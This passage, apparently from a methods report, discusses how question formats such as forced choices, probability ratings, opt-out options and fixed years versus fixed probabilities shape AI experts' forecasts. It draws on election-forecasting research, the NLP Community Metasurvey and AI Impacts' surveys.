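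The organiser could count a pick as 0.7 instead of 1 if similar picks had been right 70% of the time. The expert at 0.55 would then expect a Brier score of 0.27, and the expert at 0.95 would expect 0.11. This is fairer to the first expert but worse for the second, and it requires a record of earlier picks. The organiser could avoid converting picks into probabilities by just counting how many were right, but then both experts would get the same credit whenever A came true and would have no reason to think about how sure they are.

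### Choosing a side and then giving a confidence

A simple fix is to ask the expert, after she picks a statement, how confident she is in it, from 50% to 100%. If she picks A with 70% confidence, her probability for A is 0.70, and if she picks the complement with 70% confidence, it is 0.30. The analyst can then calculate the average, the variance split and the Brier score, if the expert's pick and her stated confidence reflect the same belief.

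Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, distinguish this half-range format from the full-range format, in which people rate the probability that a single statement is true from 0% to 100%. They reanalysed data from half-range experiments in which Swedish students answered questions such as which of two capital cities is further north, then rated their confidence from 50% ("random") to 100% ("absolute certainty").

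Researchers judge such answers by their calibration. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually find overconfidence in both formats. With the half-range format, people's average confidence is higher than the share of questions they get right. With the full-range format, statements that people consider likely turn out true less often than they predicted, and statements they consider unlikely turn out true more often.

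Overconfidence is not universal. Ariely and colleagues report that US weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, and that people are generally underconfident on topics where they get more than about 75% of answers right. Researchers disagree about what causes overconfidence. Some blame experimenters for choosing too many tricky questions, while others point to selective recall or random error in how people turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Random errors mostly don't cancel out near the lower end of the half-range format, because someone whose real confidence is 50% can only err upwards.

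Overconfidence makes experts look more divided than they are. Suppose every expert in the hesitant panel overstates her confidence by ten points, so that 54 report 0.65 for A and 46 report 0.35. The between-person share rises from 1% to 9%. That is still far below the polarised panel's 81%, so even a distorted half-range answer is much more informative than a bare choice.

Ariely and colleagues mention a weakness of the full-range format, a bias towards calling statements true, which resembles acquiescence. With the half-range format, an expert sees both statements and can't endorse both. Both formats record how sure the expert is, and neither is clearly better in every respect.

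### Why picks have forecast elections well

Forced choices are quick to answer and don't require respondents to be good with numbers. Manski wrote in 1989 that most survey researchers seemed to think people could give sensible answers to yes-or-no questions but not to questions about probabilities, although he was unsure whether they had evidence for this. That concern hardly applies to AI researchers, who work with probabilities all the time. The better argument for forced choices is that ordinary people have often been right when asked to pick the winner of an election.

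*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared two questions from surveys taken about a month before US presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. One asked people whom they would vote for, and the other asked which candidate they thought would carry their state. The candidate a majority expected to win did so in 279 of 345 state races, while the candidate a majority intended to vote for won in 239. The samples were small, averaging 38 people per state.

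Other studies have also found that people's expectations predict elections better, on average, than their voting intentions. Over the last 100 days before the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012, forecasts from expectations had 51% less error in vote shares than polls of voting intentions, and 6% less error than prediction markets, according to the election-forecasting site PollyVote. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, tested forecasts for eight British elections from 1987 to 2017, some made years ahead. Their model identified the winning party in 80% of the months when it used expectations, and in 73% when it used intentions. Before the 2015 election, expectations were right in every month and intentions in only 37% of them, but before the 1997 election, expectations were right in just 15% of months and intentions in 62%.

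Rothschild and Wolfers attribute the success to what voters know about each other. Someone predicting the winner can draw on her own vote and on what she has heard from friends, family and colleagues. In their model, people answer as if they had each polled about twenty people they know. A survey of a few dozen voters therefore collects information about several hundred.

When people's errors are independent, a majority can be much more reliable than its members. For example, if each of 101 people has a 55% chance of picking the right winner, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right about 99.9% of the time. This result is called Condorcet's jury theorem, and was published in 1785.

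Ariely and colleagues discuss a similar result for probabilities. If people base their estimates on separate evidence, the truth becomes almost certain as more estimates are averaged, even when the average itself is only slightly above 50%. If they all use the same evidence, averaging only removes some random noise. Suppose the 100 experts in the uniform panel all started at 50% and moved to 55% after seeing some evidence, so that all of them pick A. If each expert had independently found a different piece of evidence, someone who combined all of it would be practically certain of A. If all 100 had read the same paper, the combined probability would still be 55%.

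Election researchers also need a way to turn picks into forecasts. If two thirds of people expect a candidate to win, this doesn't mean that she will get two thirds of the vote or that she has a two-thirds chance of winning. Rothschild and Wolfers assume that each person sees the final vote share with a random error, and picks whichever candidate seems to be above 50%. From past races they estimate that the typical error is about 15 percentage points, which gives the formula:

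vote share = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(share of picks)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. If two thirds of people expect a candidate to win, the formula puts her vote share at about 56.5%. The formula applies the threshold model to vote shares instead of probabilities, and it works because the researchers could estimate the size of the error from 311 earlier races.

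Picks have also been wrong. Before the 2016 US election, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck used citizen forecasts, meaning people's answers about who would win, to predict that Hillary Clinton would win with 362 electoral votes. Donald Trump won. In spring 2024, when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate, polls showed voters expecting a Trump victory (Leiter and Lewis-Beck, *Citizen Forecasting for the 2024 Presidential Race*, 2024). But in the last citizen forecast before the election, 55% expected Kamala Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to (Ohio Capital Journal, 2024). Trump won. It's hard to say how bad this second miss was, because the 55% could have been sure of Harris or could have thought the race was a coin toss, and only people who were sure would have been badly wrong.

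### What long-range questions about AI lack

A voter knows part of an election's outcome in advance, because she knows how she and some of her friends will vote. Few AI experts have comparable private information about 2040. Staff at AI companies may know of unpublished results, but most experts see the same benchmarks, papers and product releases, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A bigger panel doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. Rothschild and Wolfers found that little of the variation in voters' expectations came from information they all shared, which is why adding voters helped so much.

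AI experts don't all draw the same conclusions, however, and Ariely and colleagues suggest that separate interpretations of evidence can make estimates independent, much as separate sources can. A panel of AI experts might therefore have some of the advantage that voters have, but nobody can tell how much without outcomes to check.

The time between forecast and outcome is also much longer in AI surveys. Rothschild and Wolfers collected other polls from several countries and found that the majority picked the winner in 83.4% of polls taken up to 90 days before an election, 73.6% of those taken between 90 and 180 days before, and 47.8% of those taken earlier, about the same as tossing a coin. The last figure is less reliable than it looks because 86 of the 205 early polls came from only two Australian elections, in which the majority was right just 24.4% of the time. In early British polls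 it was right 69.4% of the time. The British forecasts by Murr and colleagues also did well up to two years ahead, although their model also used the previous election result. The evidence suggests that accuracy usually falls as the time before the outcome increases, but none of it covers the ten or twenty years that AI surveys often ask about.

People's hopes also affect their picks. In the surveys that Rothschild and Wolfers used, 70.9% of respondents expected their own candidate to carry the state. Wishful thinking may explain some of this, but probably not all. In a simple version of their model, each person counts her own vote and those of about ten people she knows, and in a close race that alone leads about 63% to expect their own candidate to win. In a national sample, the biases of the two parties' supporters largely cancel out. In a survey of AI experts, enthusiastic respondents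 may outnumber worried ones, or the reverse, depending on who was invited and who replied. Rothschild and Wolfers could correct even for samples containing supporters of only one party because they could measure the bias from past results, but there are no past results for the arrival of AGI.

Short-range questions about AI meet more of these conditions. METR publishes new time horizons often enough for a survey organiser to ask experts for picks on dozens of questions, see how many are right, and work out how often forecasts picked by 54% of experts have come true. But correctly predicting next year's benchmark results wouldn't prove that experts are better than chance at predicting the 2040s. If they are worse than chance, the jury theorem implies that the majority is less likely to be right than a single expert. If each of 101 experts had only a 45% chance of being right, the majority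 would be right about 16% of the time, and inviting more experts would lower that figure.

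## How choosing, rating and the lack of an opt-out change answers

In the threshold model, an expert has a probability in mind and picks whichever statement she thinks is more likely. People don't always do this. In some experiments, most people picked one event as the more likely of two, while most people in a comparable group gave the other event a higher probability.

Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, found that choosing the likelier event and rating each event's probability can favor different events. They surveyed 305 chemistry students at Duke University on the eve of a basketball tournament. They asked one group which was more likely, Georgia Tech beating the University of North Carolina (UNC) that night or Washington State beating Washington the following night. Georgia Tech and UNC are rivals of Duke, so the students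 presumably knew much more about the first game. In this group, 59% chose Georgia Tech. A second group gave a probability for each win, and 76% gave Washington State the higher probability.

Two more groups considered the opposite results. Of those asked to choose, 74% said that UNC was more likely to beat Georgia Tech than Washington was to beat Washington State. This conflicts with the first group's answers. If Georgia Tech has a better chance than Washington State, UNC must have a worse chance than Washington. The shares who chose the familiar game should therefore add up to about 100%, but they add up to 133%.

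Fox and Levav ran seven experiments of this kind. The table shows how many people chose the familiar subject when asked about one outcome, and how many chose it when asked about the opposite outcome.

| Familiar subject / less familiar subject | Outcome / opposite | People, all versions | Chose familiar subject for the outcome | Chose it for the opposite | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's basketball team / its fencing team | Beats UNC / loses | 135 | 75% | 44% | 119% |
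| Magellan fund / Affiliated fund | At least matches the S&P 500 share index / falls short | 228 | 73% | 38% | 111% |
| Suspect with mixed evidence / suspect with neutral evidence | Guilty / innocent | 144 | 79% | 41% | 120% |
| Weather in Durham / in Chandler, Oklahoma | Average high of at least 56°F / lower | 333 | 63% | 50% | 113% |
| Best picture award / best foreign film award | Goes to one of two named films / to one of the other three | 116 | 76% | 48% | 124% |
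| US presidential election / British election | Democrats or Labour win / lose | 86 | 64% | 76% | 140% |
| Georgia Tech against UNC / Washington State against Washington | First team wins / loses | 305 | 59% | 74% | 133% |

All seven sums are above 100%, but some of the samples were very small. In the election experiment, each group that had to choose contained 21 or 22 people.

People may also care more about familiar subjects, so familiarity might not be the cause. The theft experiment helps address this problem because both suspects were invented. Three facts about employee A suggested guilt and three suggested innocence, while the six facts about employee B suggested neither. Of the people asked who was more likely to be guilty, 79% chose A. Of those asked who was more likely to be innocent, 41% chose A, whereas consistent answers would have given about 21%. The cause seems to be the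 amount of evidence on both sides.

The effect mostly disappeared when people gave probabilities. The sum fell from 140% to 109% in the election experiment and from 133% to 88% in the basketball experiment. Neither of the lower sums is reliably different from 100%. Fox and Levav also asked 117 law students about two pending court cases, one they had discussed in class and a similar one in another state. When asked to choose the more likely winner, 66% picked the defendant in the familiar case, but only 49% gave him the higher probability.

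### Why choosing favours the familiar event

Fox and Levav start from support theory, an account of how people judge probability. Let s(H) be the strength of the evidence a person can think of for an event H, and s(not H) the strength of the evidence against it. Then:

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(not H))

A respondent giving a probability has to consider the evidence for and against an event, but when choosing the more likely of two events, she can take a shortcut and compare only the evidence for each. For example, someone wondering whether rain is more likely in Phoenix or Seattle may compare how easily she remembers rainy days in each city, without thinking about the dry ones.

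Their model can be written as a score for each event, where the person picks the event with the higher score:

score of H = s(H) / s(not H)ʷ

The weight w measures how much the evidence against the event counts. If w is 1, picks and probabilities always agree. Fox and Levav suggest that w is below 1 when people choose.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could produce the basketball results. Suppose a student's evidence for a Georgia Tech win has a strength of 8 and her evidence against it a strength of 10. For a Washington State win, about which she knows little, the strengths are 3 and 2. Her probabilities are then 44% for Georgia Tech and 60% for Washington State. But if w is 0.3, Georgia Tech scores 4.0 and Washington State 2.4, so she picks Georgia Tech. When she chooses between the opposite results, a UNC win scores 5.4 and a Washington win 1.4, so she picks the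 familiar game again.

This bias shouldn't affect a forced choice between complements. Evidence against a statement is evidence for its complement, so an expert who sees both statements can consider both sides. In the formula, the statement with more support gets the higher score, whatever the value of w. Participants in the experiments compared events in two different subjects, so the results are weaker evidence against mirrored pairs than they might appear.

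The bias can return when the two statements aren't complements. Suppose a survey asks which is more likely by 2030, that AI will pass the eight-hour mark or that most European hospitals will use AI to read scans. Machine-learning researchers can think of many reasons why AI might or might not pass the mark, so they may choose that event. If the survey instead asked which was more likely not to happen, they might choose the eight-hour mark again. Health economists might choose the hospitals both times. The two professions would then seem to disagree about the future of AI, when they differ mainly in which subject they know.

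Contraries have a similar problem. The evidence against "AI will accelerate" includes all the evidence for steady progress, but that evidence doesn't support "AI will plateau". An expert who compares only the arguments for the two statements may ignore steady progress, even if she considers it the most likely outcome.

Fox and Levav's participants were mostly students, along with some customers of a video shop and visitors to an allergy clinic. Experts who often work with probabilities may be less prone to the bias, but nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with AI researchers.

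### When both opposites seem likely

When people give numeric probabilities for two opposite outcomes, the numbers usually add up to about 100%. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does Not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that the percentage scale produces much of this consistency, so it doesn't show that people feel less sure of one outcome whenever they become surer of the other. Someone who has just written 70% for one outcome knows that only 30% is left for the other, whereas words such as "very likely" have no fixed total.

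Windschitl tested this on 440 students. In one scenario, only two politicians were still candidates for an award. Some students read descriptions that made both candidates seem strong, and others read descriptions that made both seem weak. The students then rated each candidate's chances, either as a percentage or with one of 11 phrases from "impossible" to "certain", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10.

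The average total for the two candidates was 99% when both seemed weak and 105% when both seemed strong. On the verbal scale, the total rose from 10.3 to 12.4. We don't know exactly which verbal total corresponds to 100%, so only the rise is informative. Students were more confident about each candidate when the evidence for both was strong, although only one could win.

The result was less clear in a second scenario, about whether someone was a lawyer or an engineer. The verbal total rose by 0.7 and the numeric total by the equivalent of 0.5, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Windschitl then gave 151 other students a story with two suspects and the verbal scale, and their total rose from 10.2 to 12.0. The evidence that verbal certainty can rise for both opposites is therefore stronger than the evidence that using a numeric scale always prevents this.

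Choices can show the same pattern. In another experiment, 372 students read about Sally, who was either a politician or a journalist, and Pat, who was either a teacher or a librarian. Sally's description fitted both of her possible jobs well, and Pat's fitted neither of his. The students imagined betting five dollars on one of two statements. Half chose between "Sally is a politician" and "Pat is an elementary school teacher", and the other half chose between Sally being a journalist and Pat being a librarian. If the students' beliefs were consistent, about half of the bets overall should have been on Sally. But among the students who bet first, 70.4% chose Sally.

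When students gave probabilities for all four jobs before betting, only 57.5% chose Sally. Among those whose probabilities added up to 100% for each person, the share was 63.6% if they bet first and 50.0% if they gave probabilities first. Giving probabilities first seems to have changed how they thought about the bet. An AI survey could also ask for probabilities before picks, although the organiser would then hardly need the picks. Asking for a pick first and a confidence level afterwards loses this benefit.

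Opposites don't always behave this way. Windschitl discusses an earlier study by Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick that used 300 pairs of general-knowledge statements, such as whether the Monroe Doctrine came before or after the founding of the Republican Party. Verbal ratings of the two opposites balanced almost perfectly. Windschitl argues that this happened because any fact supporting one of these statements also counts directly against the other. In his own scenarios, evidence for one candidate counted against her rival only because they couldn't both win.

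Many questions about AI are more like the two politicians. One example is statement A, about METR reporting an eight-hour time horizon by the end of 2030. The best evidence for A is how fast time horizons have grown. Some of the evidence for the complement is about METR itself, which finds the newest models hard to measure and might stop publishing figures. In a split ballot, experts who see only A may think of the growth and call A very likely, while those who see only the complement may think of the measurement problems and call the complement quite likely. This would produce a surplus even if both groups had the same knowledge.

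A forced choice hides this surplus because every expert has to pick one statement. Two experts who find both statements convincing may choose differently because one thought first of the growth and the other of METR's problems. The survey would count them on opposite sides, although each would accept the other's reasons.

### When neither opposite seems likely

The probabilities people give to two opposites can also add up to less than 100%. Such judgments are called superadditive, which means that the probabilities of the parts add up to less than the probability of the whole. Fox and Levav note that some researchers have found exceptions to the rule that the probabilities of two opposites add up to 100%, and they cite *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) among them.

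Weak evidence is one possible reason. Windschitl describes experiments in which McKenzie (1998) taught people the symptoms of two invented diseases. Some learned to tell the diseases apart, while others learned about each one separately. Everyone then judged patients who had exactly one of the two. Among those who had learned separately, the probabilities for the two diseases tended to total more than 100% when a patient's symptoms fitted both, and less than 100% when they fitted neither.

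Another reason is that people may interpret a category more strictly when the question is about that category. Windschitl takes this idea from Brenner and Rottenstreich (1999), whose example is the chance that a random graduate is a salesperson rather than a social worker. The same could happen with a vague category such as "general intelligence". An expert asked how likely AI is to be generally intelligent in 2035 may think of a standard that few systems could meet, and consider that unlikely. If she is asked instead whether AI will still be narrow, she may think of systems that do only one thing, and consider that unlikely too.

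Long-range questions are the most likely to have this problem. Suppose a survey includes two opposite statements about whether AI will make people more or less religious by 2080, with the threshold chosen so that exactly one must be true. Most AI experts know of little evidence for either. Some might give them probabilities of 30% and 40%, and many would disagree with both if the survey let them. The negative surplus would be a useful warning, but a forced choice would replace it with a split between the two statements.

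If a questionnaire has several pairs, an organiser should check the surplus for each pair separately. The average could be close to zero because well-known topics where both opposites seem likely offset obscure ones where neither does.

### Answers from people who have no view

A survey may also ask experts about things they have never considered, and many will answer anyway.

Working out an opinion takes effort, so a respondent who wants to finish may settle for the first answer that seems acceptable, which survey researchers call satisficing. When she is asked whether she agrees with a statement, the easiest answer is often "agree", and this is one source of acquiescence. A forced choice removes this shortcut, but she can still pick the first statement, the one that sounds more moderate, or the one she thinks her colleagues would pick.

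A panel can agree with two opposite forecasts because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with everything, or because its members focus on supporting evidence. Acquiescence occurs however weak the evidence is, whereas a focus on supporting evidence raises agreement mainly when there is plenty of it, as with the two strong candidates in Windschitl's experiment. This focus can also affect choices between two events, where respondents can't simply say yes.

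Surveys can include a "don't know" or "no opinion" option for people without a view. McClendon and Alwin (1993) note in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* that many survey researchers believe this improves data by removing answers that aren't based on real opinions.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested the opposite possibility, that some people with real opinions choose "no opinion" to avoid the effort of working them out. They analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents, those who put little effort into the survey, and those who answered in secret instead of aloud chose "no opinion" most often. Respondents also chose it more often later in the questionnaire. These patterns suggest that fatigue and lack of effort explain some of the "no opinion"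 answers.

More importantly, Krosnick and colleagues found no loss of quality in the answers when people had no opt-out. If the missing opt-out had forced people to make up opinions, their answers should have been less stable over time and less sensitive to changes in the question that ought to matter. The researchers concluded that offering "no opinion" may not improve the data and may hide some meaningful opinions.

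These findings may not apply to AI experts. Their high level of education should make them less likely to avoid the effort of answering carefully, but most answer long questionnaires alone on a screen, which should make them more likely to. Stable answers also don't show that a forecast has much evidence or reasoning behind it. An expert with no view about 2040 could pick the same statement this year and next because it sounds more moderate.

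Suppose that, of 100 experts, 30 expect statement A, 10 expect its complement and 60 have no view. If the survey offers a "don't know" answer, its results match these numbers. Without that answer, the 60 have to choose. If the wording leads 24 of them to A and 36 to the complement, the result is 54 to 46. Readers couldn't tell from that split that three quarters of the experts with a view expected A.

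Now suppose Krosnick and colleagues' concern applies, and 30 of the 60 experts who chose "don't know" could have reached a view with a few minutes' thought, 10 for A and 20 for the complement. A would then have the support of 40 of the 70 experts who could form a view, or 57%. The forced-choice result of 54% is closer to this than the 75% among those who gave a view when the opt-out was available, but only because the errors of the other 30 happened to be small. With different wording, it could have been much further off. Both versions can mislead, so a cautious organiser would offer the opt-out to a random half of the panel and compare the results.

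A neutral answer in the middle of a scale doesn't mean the same as "don't know". An expert who has studied the arguments and finds them balanced can honestly choose the middle. But an expert who has no idea may choose it too, perhaps because it is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance about her own field. If a survey offers only one of these two answers, both kinds of expert will probably choose it.

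### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "I don't know"

Asking for a probability removes the need to pick a side, but people who have no idea can still answer 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys in which an unusually large number of people answered 50 when asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they found that this excess disappeared when people marked their answers on a scale with the options printed on it instead of writing a number in a blank. They concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty".

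The excess of 50% answers is easy to notice for unlikely events, because a real 50% would be surprising, but it can still distort the results. Suppose 80 of 100 experts give a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The average rises from 10% to 18%. When the variance is split into within-person and between-person parts, 17% of it counts as disagreement between experts, although everyone who has a view holds the same one. In a forced choice, the 20 might divide evenly, and the result would be 90 to 10 against the catastrophe.

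The excess is much harder to see on questions where experts' probabilities really are near one half. Fox and Levav mention a financial analyst who knows many good arguments for and against a rise in US unemployment and puts the chance at 50%. He also says 50% for Djibouti, though he can think of only a vague argument or two on each side. His US answer reflects what he knows, while his Djibouti answer reflects mostly ignorance. In a forced choice, he would pick a side arbitrarily in both cases. A "don't know" option might separate them, since he could choose it for Djibouti but not for the US.

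A follow-up question can also separate respondents who have an estimate from those who don't know. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. An AI survey could ask the same thing after each probability, with little extra effort for the respondent. The organiser could then report the results with and without the people who said they didn't know.

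If nobody asked a follow-up question, an analyst can still try to correct the data. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) looks at how to redistribute excess 50s across other probabilities. The analyst has to assume what the people who wrote 50 would have said on a better scale, which is risky for AI forecasts because many of the 50s may be sincere. Using a better scale from the start is safer. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared several formats, and answers on visual scales seemed slightly more valid than numbers written in a blank space. People preferred a straight line with marked values, whether or not they were good with numbers.

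### A survey of AI researchers without a neutral answer

The NLP Community Metasurvey shows what happens when researchers in the field can't choose a neutral answer but can opt out. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), reports the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Most were academics, and 58% were in the United States. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its results shouldn't be read as current opinion.

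Respondents rated statements on a four-point scale: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral answer because they wanted people to think about where they stood, and they told respondents to use the "weakly" answers even for a slight preference. People who couldn't make a judgment could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they were insufficiently informed, or that they preferred not to say.

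These opt-outs made up less than 20% of the answers to every question, and less than 10% for three quarters of the questions. The most common was "Insufficiently informed". Many respondents chose it for questions about whether particular lines of research were on the wrong track, and for two forecasts about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Even specialists were therefore more willing to say they didn't know when the question was about the future of their field or about other people's specialities.

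Some people who disliked a question answered it anyway. Michael and colleagues deliberately didn't define "understand" when they asked whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Many respondents commented that the lack of a definition made that section's questions harder, but only 3% to 5% called any of them ill-posed. A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that respondents were happy with a question.

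The published percentages exclude respondents who opted out, as is common. If 20% opt out and the rest split evenly, the published figure for agreement is 50%, although only 40% of all respondents agreed. The difference matters little at this survey's opt-out rates, but readers need to know those rates to judge its size.

The four-point scale also shows how weak some of the opinions were. Thirty percent of respondents agreed that an NLP winter would come within ten years, but only 7% agreed outright, and the rest of that group agreed weakly.

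Two of the statements could hardly both be true, but both could be false. One was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The other was that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some of these problems. Only 17% agreed with the first, and 50% with the second. Even if nobody agreed with both, about a third of those who took a side must have rejected both. They may have thought that the field needed new ideas, but not from linguistics. A forced choice between the two statements would have made respondents look divided between scaling and linguistics.

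Michael et al. also asked respondents to predict what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 20% to 40%. The table compares the average predictions with the actual results for some of the statements.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
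| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field should make more use of other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Respondents expected a near-even split on four of these statements but were right about only one. Their largest error in the survey was on scaling, where they predicted 47% agreement and actual agreement was 17%. The few who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident.

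Average predictions near 50% don't show that researchers believed their field was divided on all these questions. The predictions about scaling varied a lot, so many individuals must have expected a clear majority one way or the other. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues point out, so the averages may partly reflect uncertainty rather than an expected even split.

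Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher might disagree with the statement about scaling because she thinks it is false, or because she associates it with a camp she doesn't want to join. Having to take a side probably makes signaling more tempting, since she can't avoid both camps by giving a neutral answer.

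Michael and colleagues looked for groups of opinions that went together and found a pattern running from enthusiasm for large models to scepticism about them. It accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the data, which included respondents' backgrounds as well as their opinions. A researcher's view on one controversial question was therefore a poor guide to her views on the others.

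## Wording effects in surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has tested how wording affects AI researchers' forecasts. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI goes to people who have recently published at the field's leading conferences and journals, and random groups of them get different versions of some questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which introduces a fourth wave from 2024, reports that the survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Almost all of the 2023 questions had also appeared in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the waves are fairly easy to compare. The forecasts below show what researchers expected when they answered, and many would probably give different dates now.

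### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two formats, which it calls fixed years and fixed probabilities. In 2023, a random half of the respondents got the fixed-years format and gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got the fixed-probabilities format and gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent had the same format throughout.

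The most quoted milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For HLMI, the last fixed year was 40 years away instead of 50 because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier wave for consistency.

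A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve in either format. For example, an invented respondent might think that the chance of HLMI still being out of reach halves every 20 years. Her probability that HLMI is feasible within t years is then:

probability = 1 − 2^(−t/20)

With fixed years, she gives probabilities of 29%, 50% and 75% for 10, 20 and 40 years. With fixed probabilities, she gives 3, 20 and 66 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. All six answers come from the same formula, so a smooth curve drawn through either set of three would be roughly the same. In their paper on the 2016 wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two formats "logically equivalent" apart from the points they sample, but they found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

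The table compares the invented respondent with the median answers from 2023. The medians come from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented respondent | 29% | 50% | 75% | 3 | 20 | 66 |
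| Median answers in 2023 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 5 | 20 | 50 |

The invented respondent's forecast reaches 50% after 20 years in both formats. The real respondents' forecasts reached 50% after 20 years with fixed probabilities and after 40 years with fixed years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, with 50% reached after 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. They gave the two formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047.

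That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. But the format did not cause that move, since even the later of the two 2023 figures was sooner than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

The gap was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that the format affected answers to every question about timing. Their statistical model, which controlled for region, seniority and other characteristics, implies that fixed probabilities shortened the forecast time until HLMI by about 29%. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1% to 49%) because there were only 352 respondents. It can't be compared directly with the halving in 2023, because the model used individual forecasts instead of the average curve.

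The gap also appeared for less ambitious milestones. In 2023, when respondents were given fixed years and asked how likely it was that the work of retail salespeople would be automated by then, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski shows that when respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier for a 50% chance.

It isn't clear why fixed years lead to later forecasts. The HLMI answers don't fit the explanation that unsure people choose probabilities near the middle of the percentage scale, as with the "fifty-fifty" answers that Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin studied. That would lower the probabilities for distant years but raise those for near ones, and fixed years gave lower probabilities for both. With fixed probabilities, the median curve passes 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20, so it should be somewhere above 20% after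 10 years, but the median answer with fixed years was 10%.

Another possibility is that asking "how many years until" suggests that the milestone will be reached eventually, whereas asking for a probability leaves more room for doubt. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a number of years could answer "never", but they had to type it into a box meant for a number. AI Impacts could test this by offering a "never" button to a random half of these respondents.

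A survey that uses two question formats can detect a gap between the answers only if it asks both groups about the same part of the curve. The 2025 survey on subjective experience in AI systems also asked for both probabilities and dates, but its median answers concern different points on the curve. Those answers could easily lie on one rising curve, but they are also compatible with a large format effect.

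### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers have consistently expected FAOL several decades later than HLMI, although the two sound similar. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

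| Survey wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | Time until FAOL divided by time until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The gap between HLMI and FAOL has shrunk by almost half in years since 2022, but only because researchers expect both sooner. Relative to the time remaining, the gap has grown in every wave. Portfolio gives only combined dates, so its report doesn't show whether asking about fixed years still produced later forecasts than asking about fixed probabilities.

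Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they suggest several explanations. A new survey could test each one.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The word "occupations" makes automation seem further off than "tasks" does | The gap remains when the two questions are otherwise identical |
| Respondents expect a major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question tells them to ignore | FAOL moves earlier when its question has the same instruction |
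| Thinking about particular jobs makes full automation seem harder | FAOL moves earlier when respondents answer it before the questions about particular jobs |
| Respondents include physical work in occupations but not in tasks | HLMI moves later when its question mentions physical tasks |
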